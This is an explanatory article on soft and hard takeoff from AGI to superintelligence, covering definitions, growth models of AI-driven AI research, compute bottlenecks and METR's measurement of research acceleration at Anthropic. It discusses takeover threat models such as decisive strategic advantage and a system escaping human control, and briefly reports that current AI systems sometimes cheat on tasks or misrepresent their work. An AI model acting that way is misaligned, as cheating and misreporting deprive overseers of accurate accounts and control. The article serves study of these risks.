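# Soft and hard takeoff to artificial general intelligence, and when it matters who develops it first

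## What a takeoff is, and what makes it soft or hard

A takeoff is the passage from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual work. These definitions vary slightly between writers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as human-level performance on most economically valuable work, while questions in expert surveys are often about machines that beat people at every task.

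A takeoff is soft if it lasts years or decades, long enough for others to follow and respond, and hard if it lasts months or less. The glossary of LessWrong, a web forum that has hosted much of the debate, uses the same boundary. People who expect a hard takeoff usually argue from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better.

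### Where the idea came from

The argument goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good, a statistician, imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes the passage in his essay *Technological Singularity*, including Good's guess that the machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century.

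Good got the date wrong, but his argument does not depend on it. The passage also does not specify how fast the intelligence explosion would be. If each new machine needed fifteen years to design the next, the explosion would take generations.

Vinge named the two speeds. In a September 1998 email discussion, preserved in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) by Finney, Hanson and colleagues, he sorted possible futures into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no "singularity" (his word for the arrival of superhuman intelligence). He gave no durations there, but he did in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005). A soft takeoff takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious precursors. He saw reasons for hope in a soft takeoff but very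 few in a hard one, whose onset he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake.

In 2008 the blog post *Better word than "singularity"* reported that students of the subject regularly used both terms. That year the economist Robin Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in front of an audience of blog readers. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries, while Yudkowsky argued against this view.

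### Two definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff by the clock in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His clock starts at human-level machine intelligence and stops when a machine has become radically superintelligent. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists his three bands:

- a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries;
- a moderate takeoff takes months or years;
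- a fast takeoff takes minutes to days.

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but he did not rule out a slow one. A takeoff of three weeks falls in a gap between his fast and moderate bands, and one of ten years is on the edge between moderate and slow. His moderate band also includes both hard and soft takeoffs, since months count as hard and years as soft.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. By the same ratio, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) presents this definition alongside Bostrom's and makes explicit that the longer doubling has to finish before the shorter one starts.

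An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 per cent. In Christiano's "slow" takeoff, then, the world economy grows at roughly six times its usual rate, and then faster. In the fast scenario he describes, growth jumps from 3 per cent to 3,000 per cent a year without an intermediate period at 30 per cent.

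AI Impacts checked whether growth in world output has ever accelerated abruptly enough to count as fast on this test, and found one fairly clear case and one probable one. In the clearer case, output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, whereas every earlier doubling had taken more than four thousand. In the probable case, output doubled in the six thousand years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period that includes the beginning of agriculture, and every earlier doubling had apparently taken more than twenty-four thousand. Estimates of output for these periods rest on little evidence. Nothing since 3000 BC qualifies, including the Industrial Revolution, so a takeoff that fails Christiano's test for "slow" would be a sharper break in growth than any in the last five thousand years.

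### Four things that the words run together

According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, people who argue for a "slow" or a "fast" takeoff often mean quite different things by those words. Much of the confusion comes from four properties that can vary independently: how long the takeoff lasts, whether it contains a jump, whether one looks inside the laboratory or outside it, and when it begins.

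**Duration and discontinuity.** A discontinuity is a jump in capability worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. A short takeoff need not contain one, because a steep curve can still be smooth. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* notes that one can model a system's capability as a continuous function even in a hard takeoff, so the claim that progress will be continuous, taken literally, rules out very little. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* blames the words "slow" and "fast" for years of misunderstanding, and prefers "smooth" and "sharp". It also accepts "soft" and "hard", as terms with somewhat more history. But "hard" has also combined separate properties, since Vinge described a hard takeoff in 2005 as both very short and without warning.

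**The speed of AI progress and the speed of its impact.** A set of slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, distinguishes how fast AI improves from how fast its impact on the world grows. The two speeds can differ greatly. In a 1998 discussion with colleagues, Hal Finney predicted that ideas would leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. He called the resulting strain "social shear", and he doubted that economic growth would be the best measure of progress. Hanson replied that this was not new, since people have always had more ideas than they could carry out, and the rate at which society absorbs change has long limited growth.

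Expert forecasts contain a similar gap. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The later milestone requires deployment as well as capability, but the survey did not measure how long deployment takes. Rewording a question can move such answers by ten to fifteen years, which is much less than the 69 years between the two medians.

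This gap is Yudkowsky's main reason for rejecting output as a yardstick. In the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he argues that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval and manufacture take up nearly all the time. Likewise, an AI that can drive a car cannot make a regulator allow it on the road. He expects world output to stay on its usual path until a system arrives that can bypass such obstacles, and then expects catastrophe within moments, without a year of spectacular growth first. Christiano's test assumes that AI somewhat weaker than AGI would already be worth a great deal to the economy, which he defends as part of the case for gradual progress. If he is wrong, the definition loses much of its use, because output could not be used to detect a takeoff until it was over.

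Output can be a misleading measure of progress even when progress is steady, as *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out. Suppose the part of the economy without AI produces a constant 100 units a year, and the part that runs on AI starts at 0.01 units and grows tenfold every year. Total output is 110 units after three years, 200 after four and 1,100 after five. The first one-year doubling, from 112.5 to 225, begins when the AI part reaches 12.5 units. Before that point, total output grows by no more than 12.5 per cent in any four-year period. This takeoff is therefore fast by Christiano's test, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout and was too small to make much difference to the total until near the end.

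**When the takeoff begins.** The date of AGI and the length of the takeoff are separate forecasts. One person may expect AGI in 2030 and superintelligence twenty years later, while another expects AGI in 2060 and superintelligence within a month. The length also depends on where the measurement starts and stops. Bostrom measures from human-level AI to superintelligence. The researcher Tom Davidson's model, described in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, measures from AI that could automate 20 per cent of jobs to AI that could automate all of them. Suppose AI reaches the 20 per cent mark in 2030, reaches human level at every job in 2034, and becomes superintelligent three months after that. The takeoff then lasts four years by Davidson's measure and three months by Bostrom's.

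Starting dates also explain why a "slow" takeoff is sometimes called the faster one. If two curves reach superintelligence on the same day, the gradual curve is higher than the abrupt one at every earlier moment, because gradual progress produces strong AI sooner. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* makes this point, and Christiano opens his essay with a version of it. Yudkowsky objects to holding the day of superintelligence fixed. In his picture, the gradual curve starts to rise shortly before the abrupt one peaks, and reaches the top later. Both comparisons are geometrically sound, but they disagree about which date to hold fixed, and neither definition of takeoff settles that.

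### Three test cases

If AI capability rose smoothly, without jumps, from human level to far beyond it in three months, the takeoff would be moderate in Bostrom's bands and hard by the plainer division into years and months. Under Christiano's test, the answer depends on what the economy did beforehand. If weaker AI had already spread so widely that world output doubled between 2030 and 2034, and the three months fell in 2035, the takeoff would be slow. If the economy was still growing by 3 per cent a year when the three months began, and output then doubled within a year, it would be fast.

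A single jump followed by a twenty-year plateau can count as a slow takeoff by Bostrom's definition and a fast one by Christiano's. Suppose AI jumps from well below human level to AGI, and progress then stalls for two decades before superintelligence arrives. Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, so the takeoff is slow despite the large jump. Yet if anyone can copy the human-level AI, world output might double within a year of its arrival, with no four-year doubling before it, which makes the takeoff fast by Christiano's test. If firms instead took a decade to reorganize around the new systems, a four-year doubling might well come first, and the two definitions would agree. If the jump had ended at superintelligence, the takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's definition regardless of the plateau that followed.

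The third case is a laboratory that progresses gradually from AGI to superintelligence over ten years, keeps all of it secret, and releases the result in a day. Ten years is on the border between Bostrom's moderate and slow bands, so the takeoff counts as soft if judged by its duration. World output barely changes in those ten years. If it then doubles within a year of the release, the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test. But if factories, permits and habits slow the system's adoption, as Hanson's remark about absorption suggests they might, output could still double over four years before it first doubles in one, and the takeoff would be slow. Either way, the ten years of gradual progress matter little to people outside the laboratory, because they had no chance to follow it or respond, and the chance to respond was the reason for caring about a soft takeoff.

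### Who comes first

A lead is the calendar time by which one developer is ahead of the next. Diffusion is the spread of designs, trained models and know-how from the first developer to others. "Decisive strategic advantage" is Bostrom's term for superiority great enough to let its holder dominate the world.

In Christiano's sketch of the fast scenario, whoever builds AGI has a decisive strategic advantage. The simplest reason is timing. A developer with a six-month lead and a three-month takeoff has superintelligence before the next developer has AGI. In a ten-year takeoff, the same lead leaves the follower close behind throughout, provided that the follower keeps working and neither side pulls away. Secrecy can leave the follower less secure, as the third case shows, and a leak can weaken the leader's position in a hard takeoff. Good's proviso that the machine be docile also matters, because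 a developer who cannot control the system has no advantage to use.

How much it matters which firm, state or group first builds AGI depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with that developer's lead, and on how quickly the technology spreads. If the first developer can turn its head start into dominance, its aims and competence will affect everyone. If others soon have systems nearly as good, much less may depend on the first developer's aims and competence.

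## How AI that improves AI could produce a hard takeoff

For Good's intelligence explosion to produce a hard takeoff, each round of improvement has to come quickly and make the next one larger or faster. The modern version of the argument has four premises:

1. AI can do AI research.
2. A developer can copy that AI into a very large workforce.
3. The workforce builds better AI.
4. The gains outrun diminishing returns, so progress speeds up.

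Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. An explosion that began at AGI and continued to superintelligence would be a hard takeoff. They think this is possible, though the evidence is preliminary and partly conflicting. The group includes the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and some members work at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate AI research.

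### Can AI do AI research?

According to Chan and colleagues, the best AI systems can now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. One experimental system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, where standards can be laxer than on the main track. But current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. These results also don't measure how much AI already speeds up the laboratories' work.

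AI research may be easier to automate than most work because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also know their own workflows well and have a strong commercial reason to automate them first.

Nathan Lambert is more sceptical. In *State of play of AI progress*, on the newsletter Interconnects, he expects AI to become reliable at many tasks without transforming any one field. He thinks AI will be far better than people at finding bugs, but the software it works on will still face much the same constraints. Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a rapid explosion is likely, replied on Interconnects by restating the argument of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. He considers it at least 20 per cent likely that laboratories will fully automate research engineering within a few years. The argument is that people working without AI might then need about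 five more years to build a system that can do all of AI research, and very fast automated engineers could shorten that time. The two disagree about how much of the remaining work fast engineering can speed up. If most of that work is choosing what to try and waiting for results, better coders will not shorten it much.

### A workforce of millions

A company can run as many copies of a trained model as its computers allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers if it had an expert-level system. Allowing for a factor of ten error in each direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate divides the roughly 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate each day by the work of one researcher in a day, taken to be about 500,000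 tokens. Models produced that many on a set of AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems and that OpenAI would use all of this capacity for research.

However, a head count is a poor measure of researchers' quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the standard economic model adds all researchers together into one quantity. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, similarly suggest that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an early language model, would arguably have little effect on the world.

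This objection applies strongly to many weak systems, but much less to copies of a system that is already as good as the best people. It can also support the argument for an explosion. As Chan and colleagues note, if talent matters more than numbers, each gain in ability adds more to research than a head count would show.

### How better AI enlarges the workforce

In Tadepalli's model, better AI adds to research through efficiency and capability, and progress in one cannot replace progress in the other. Efficiency is the research output per unit of computing power on tasks AI can already do, so doubling it doubles the research labour that the same computers supply. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

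If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit how fast research can go. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of the work instantly and all the human researchers move to the other 10 per cent. If every task is indispensable, research can then go at most ten times as fast as it would with people alone. If researchers can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another, the limit is higher, at about 370 times under Tadepalli's main assumption about how far they can do this. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the number of automated researchers does not grow.

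Other technologies have feedback loops too. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design software. Chan and colleagues argue that AI research may differ because AI could take over a growing share of the work in the loop, and eventually all of it. They expect that after full automation, even today's rate of efficiency improvement would enlarge the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

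### When growth speeds itself up

A growing workforce does not guarantee accelerating progress, because each new improvement may be harder to find than the last. A simple equation covers both possibilities. Let A be the level of AI technology, and let its rate of change depend on its current level:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here k is a constant, and the exponent r determines which of three regimes the growth falls into.

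- If r is below 1, A grows more slowly than an exponential. For r between 0 and 1 it still rises faster and faster in absolute terms, but its percentage growth rate falls.
- If r equals 1, the percentage growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially.
- If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with A, and A goes to infinity at a finite time t*.

To find t*, divide both sides by A^r and integrate from the starting level A₀:

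(A₀^(1−r) − A^(1−r)) / (r−1) = kt

With r above 1, the exponent 1−r is negative, so the term A^(1−r) shrinks to zero as A grows without limit. That leaves t* = A₀^(1−r) / ((r−1)k). The proportional growth rate at the start is g = kA₀^(r−1), and substituting it gives

t* = 1 / ((r−1)g)

If r = 1.5 and g = 1 a year, then t* = 1 / (0.5 × 1) = 2 years. If growth stayed constant at that starting rate, A would multiply by about 2.7 in a year. The table shows A as a multiple of its starting level, with the same starting growth rate in each column.

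| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.8 years | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 1.98 years | 4.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 |

After a year the three columns are still fairly close. Most of the growth in the last column comes in the final weeks, so the early part of such a curve gives little warning of the rest.

Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that people who use models in which A becomes infinite at t* generally expect them to fail before then. Such a model can still be useful if it describes growth well over a large range of capability before t*.

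### What sets the exponent

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, derives r from a model of research by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. λ measures how well research divides among many people. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the pace, because people duplicate each other's work or have trouble coordinating, which economists call "stepping on toes".

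The parameter β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, an effect called "fishing out". If β is 0, a fixed group of researchers can grow A at a constant percentage rate. If β is 1, the same group adds the same absolute amount to A each year, so the percentage growth rate falls over time.

With human researchers, L does not rise automatically when A does. The loop closes when AI does the research. Let A measure the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power available to run it, so that research labour is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

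dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the earlier growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1 when λ is greater than β, which means the extra labour from better AI more than makes up for ideas becoming harder to find.

In this model, AI becomes more plentiful but not more intelligent, so Ord suggests "labour explosion" would be a better name for the result. He regards this result as something of a lower bound, since the automated researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

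Many other papers use the letter r for a different quantity, the returns to research effort, which is usually λ/β. It measures how many times AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Both quantities cross 1 when λ equals β, but they usually differ otherwise. With g = 1 a year, if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the returns to research effort are 2, the exponent is 1.5, and the blow-up takes two years. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the returns are still 2, but the exponent is 1.25 and the blow-up takes four years. Readers therefore need to check which definition a paper uses before putting its r into the formula for t*.

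### Estimates of the returns

Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated λ/β in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and compared it with gains in software efficiency. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. But the uncertainty is large, and the whole 90 per cent interval lies above 1 only for language models, where it runs from 1.07 to 3.21.

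Chan and colleagues then calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the exponent in the growth equation is 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, in line with recent software progress. After about 17 months, the growth rate is more than ten times as high, so progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

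This calculation is cautious in that it assumes the first doubling happens at today's pace, with no immediate jump in speed when millions of automated researchers arrive. But it also depends on a λ above 1, which implies that doubling the researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ord and Tadepalli both assume that λ is at most 1, since researchers get in each other's way. Halving both parameters leaves the returns at about 1.39 but lowers the exponent to about 1.2, so the tenfold speed-up takes about 32 months instead of 17. An estimate of the returns alone is therefore not enough to tell whether an explosion would take one year or three.

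Other estimates are closer to the threshold. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a similar model, in which computing power is constant and research labour rises in proportion to the level of software. In Tadepalli's comparison of published figures, the paper's central estimate of the returns is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. An estimate for computer chess is 0.83.

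Tadepalli's own estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability he uses the time horizon measured by the evaluation organisation METR, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that an AI completes 50 per cent of the time. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, though the interval for this estimate also extends below 1. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs. A more robust result is that efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of the simulations.

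Returns below 1 would not rule out a hard takeoff, because the threshold concerns whether acceleration can sustain itself in the long run. Ho and Whitfill note that the short run may be more complicated. Suppose λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, so the returns are 0.8 and the exponent is 0.9. If automation raises the number of researchers from 2,000 to 20 million, progress immediately becomes about 40 times as fast. It then slows, but with an exponent of 0.9 the growth rate halves only once software is about a thousand times better. If software was getting twice as good every 4.5 months before automation, that thousandfold gain takes about seven weeks. This example ignores every limit except diminishing returns, and several of the other limits could prevent such a rapid gain.

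### Compute, data and tasks that resist automation

The frictions Chan and colleagues discuss are diminishing returns, limits on computing power (compute) and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes. Limited compute is the most serious challenge to the estimates above, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and the supply of chips hardly changes in an explosion driven by software alone.

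Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether research labour can replace compute. If the two are strong complements, so that more labour cannot make up for a shortage of compute, an explosion stalls however many automated researchers there are. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if the compute needed for useful experiments grows in proportion to the compute used in the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not remove this obstacle by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and better prediction methods could weaken the link between the size of the largest training runs and the size of useful experiments.

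Ho and Whitfill also calculate how a milder bottleneck would change their estimates. They assume that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input and labour for one-third, and that each can partly replace the other. If compute stays fixed, only labour's share can grow, so they divide the returns by three. Central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then become 0.4 to 0.63, all below the threshold. The upper end of the interval for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07.

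A second method in the same article, based on OpenAI data from 2022 to 2025, supports a similar conclusion. Spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and staff at about 0.85. With the two-thirds weight on compute, research inputs grew at about 1.15 a year. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, so the returns were slightly below 1 even before the division by three. This method ignores research done outside the company, which may have grown more slowly, and including it would raise the estimate. Still, the tenfold speed-up in 17 months depends on leaving out a correction that the researchers behind the estimates consider important. Chan and colleagues attach the important condition that no other bottleneck emerges.

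Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a stronger version of the objection, in which even unlimited research labour could speed up software progress only about 30 times. The ceiling comes from a standard economic formula in which a parameter, ρ, represents how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is −0.2 and the two inputs have equal weight, the maximum speed-up is 2^(1/0.2), or 32 times. A 30-fold speed-up would still fit a year of progress into about 12 days, although diminishing returns would slow progress once research input reached the ceiling.

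The ratio of researchers to compute has changed by orders of magnitude over the field's history without either becoming a hard limit, which counts against a low ceiling. Defenders of the objection can reply that the scarce resource is experiments close to the size of the largest models, since even rich laboratories can run only a few. Ho and Whitfill propose testing such claims directly, for example by randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they discover.

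Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own training data by attempting problems and learning from whether they succeed. This partly works for AI research too, because a system can make a change and measure the result quickly. In fields such as biology, feedback may depend on slower physical experiments.

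There is much less evidence on hard-to-automate tasks. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automation that advances quickly enough can produce explosive growth even though some tasks still need people, but nobody has good data on which tasks those will be. Tadepalli's capability estimate addresses the same problem, but his model covers only the compute that runs automated researchers, not shortages of compute for experiments or for training new models. His 49 per cent estimate therefore can't be used to answer the compute objection.

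### How long each round takes

Some steps cannot go much faster however many researchers work on them. Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most important example, since they can take three months or more. Ho and Whitfill observe that even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The growth equation leaves out this delay because it treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next.

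Ord replaces continuous growth with separate rounds of the self-improvement loop, and the time each round takes is called the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, A cannot reach infinity at a finite date, because only a limited number of rounds fit before that date and each adds a finite amount. With a minimum of three months, for example, at most four rounds fit in a year.

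His theorem gives two conditions for growth to a vertical asymptote. The generation times must shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, and A must grow without limit over successive rounds. If the first round takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a year. If the times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum has no limit and there is no asymptote.

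Ord compares two cases to show that larger gains per round cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. In the first, generation times shrink as 1/n, where n is the number of the round, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. Growth is extraordinarily fast but never reaches an asymptote. In the second, generation times shrink as 1/n^1.01 and the nth round adds only 1/n to A. This growth does reach an asymptote, even though each round adds less than the one before.

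In an older example, from 1985 by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, generation times shrink as required. Suppose computer speed doubles after two years, and AI researchers running on the faster machines then work twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the infinite series ends after four years in total. Real chips would not follow this schedule, because each generation takes time to manufacture and has so far needed more labour and capital than the last. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

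The theorem rules out a vertical asymptote, but a hard takeoff does not need one. Suppose each generation takes three months, and successive generations multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. After one year, A is more than 32,000 times its starting level. Growth is much faster than exponential, but there is no asymptote because the generation time stays constant. Ord concludes that once a model includes generation time, such growth is the normal outcome whenever gains rise more than in proportion to A and generation times do not shrink to zero.

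He also describes a path he finds plausible. At first A grows exponentially, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over the work, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, A grows exponentially again, now at machine speed, then levels off as it approaches some limit. The period between human speed and the plateau could be short. Even a constant tenfold speed-up, which is not an explosion in the mathematical sense, would produce a decade of progress each year.

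The plateau could come early. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) names the AI researcher François Chollet among critics who think basic constraints or diminishing returns will prevent a rapid rise beyond human understanding and control. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data. An explosion that stopped at one of these might end well short of the best possible intelligence, and perhaps short of superintelligence.

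Reaching infinity on some measure would not guarantee superintelligence either. If A is the average time an AI works before making a mistake, an infinite A means only that the AI is perfectly reliable at the tasks measured, and it may still lack other skills.

Measuring capabilities during an explosion would not easily reveal its future course. If a capability measure grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, growth would be faster than exponential. But even if that pattern continued indefinitely, it would have no vertical asymptote, meaning the measure would not go to infinity at a finite date. Because local growth rates cannot show whether there is an asymptote, Ord suggests that governments might require laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training runs.

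### Software explosions and chip explosions

Generation times are also the reason to treat software separately from chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, analyses three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology or chip production. A software explosion uses only the first loop. An "AI-technology" explosion combines better software with better chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion adds the production of more chips.

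Only a software explosion could plausibly be over in months. A developer can install an improved algorithm on its existing computers almost immediately and use the better system for the next round. Chan and colleagues explain that better chips usually need years of manufacturing and construction before anyone can use them for research. According to Ord, developing a successor to the machines that print the finest chip patterns could take decades, while improving the main training process takes months and improving the software wrapped around a finished model may take seconds. Improvements to that software change only a small part of the system, so the gains would probably run out quickly if the model itself stayed the same.

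A takeoff lasting a few months would therefore have to run mostly on chips that already existed or were nearly ready when it began. If the compute objection is right and software progress needs more chips for experiments, researchers would have to wait for factories to make them, and the takeoff would stretch towards years, too slow to count as a hard one.

Chip loops would still matter if a software explosion never happened or soon levelled off. Davidson and colleagues think that explosions involving hardware might start more gradually but later become very fast. They estimate that each loop could raise effective compute, which counts gains in software as well as hardware, by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. They also expect a full-stack explosion to spread power across many countries and industries, whereas a software explosion would concentrate it in one company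 or country.

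## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

If the feedback loop is already operating, AI should be improving faster than before because AI is helping with the research, and the pace should keep rising as AI gets better. A faster pace alone could come from hiring or buying more chips. A one-time doubling of research speed from AI would speed up progress but wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion. The exponent in the growth equation is above 1 only if each improvement raises the growth rate further.

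Diminishing returns make a self-sustaining loop harder to achieve. Suppose β is 0.5, λ is 1, and AI software becomes four times as efficient in a year. Because ideas are harder to find, the same research effort produces only half the growth rate. Research labour has to double to keep the growth rate constant, and quadruple to double it. Laboratories can hire more researchers, but the loop sustains itself only if AI supplies the extra labour.

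### Why faster coding does not settle it

The news site The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before they had coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with little supervision). Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Lines of code are a poor measure of value, and in late 2025 Anthropic's Claude models wrote somewhat worse code than its staff did.

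Even a true eightfold gain in coding might not speed up research very much. Suppose a project needs four weeks of coding and six weeks of planning and waiting for experiments. If coding becomes eight times as fast, it takes half a week, and the project takes six and a half weeks instead of ten, which makes research about 1.5 times as fast.

Deciding what to work on is one of the slower parts of AI research to automate. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic compares Claude's progress to a career. New employees carry out tasks that others specify, more experienced ones get a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. Claude still has large performance gaps in using judgement to choose goals. Anthropic regards these gaps as the difference between current AI and a system that could design its own successor.

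Asking people how much AI helps them is not very reliable either. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier METR trial in which AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20 per cent slower. The data came from February to June 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current tools. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 but no longer trusts the data. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

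In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research. In a review that May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate because the survey was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked the important possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

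### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR then looked for such a speed-up from inside the company and published its results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

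METR thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because AI research has diminishing returns and depends on ever more compute. Some other research input would have to grow remarkably fast to produce one.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The scale is designed so that exponential growth in capability appears as a straight line. METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. At the old pace, the last year's progress would have taken about two years.

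The table sets this estimate beside others. The first two come from system cards, the technical reports that Anthropic publishes with its models.

| Source | Pace compared with the earlier rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 | company estimate, September 2026 |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | company estimate |
| METR | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) | scores including new unreleased models |
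| METR | 1.1 to 2.9 | range across other ways of analysing the scores |
| METR | 1.4 | models from all developers included |
| METR | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) | overall judgement from all the evidence |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.5 in the Haiku card because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Three such models finished training between July and October. The rise therefore does not mean that progress sped up that much in six weeks.

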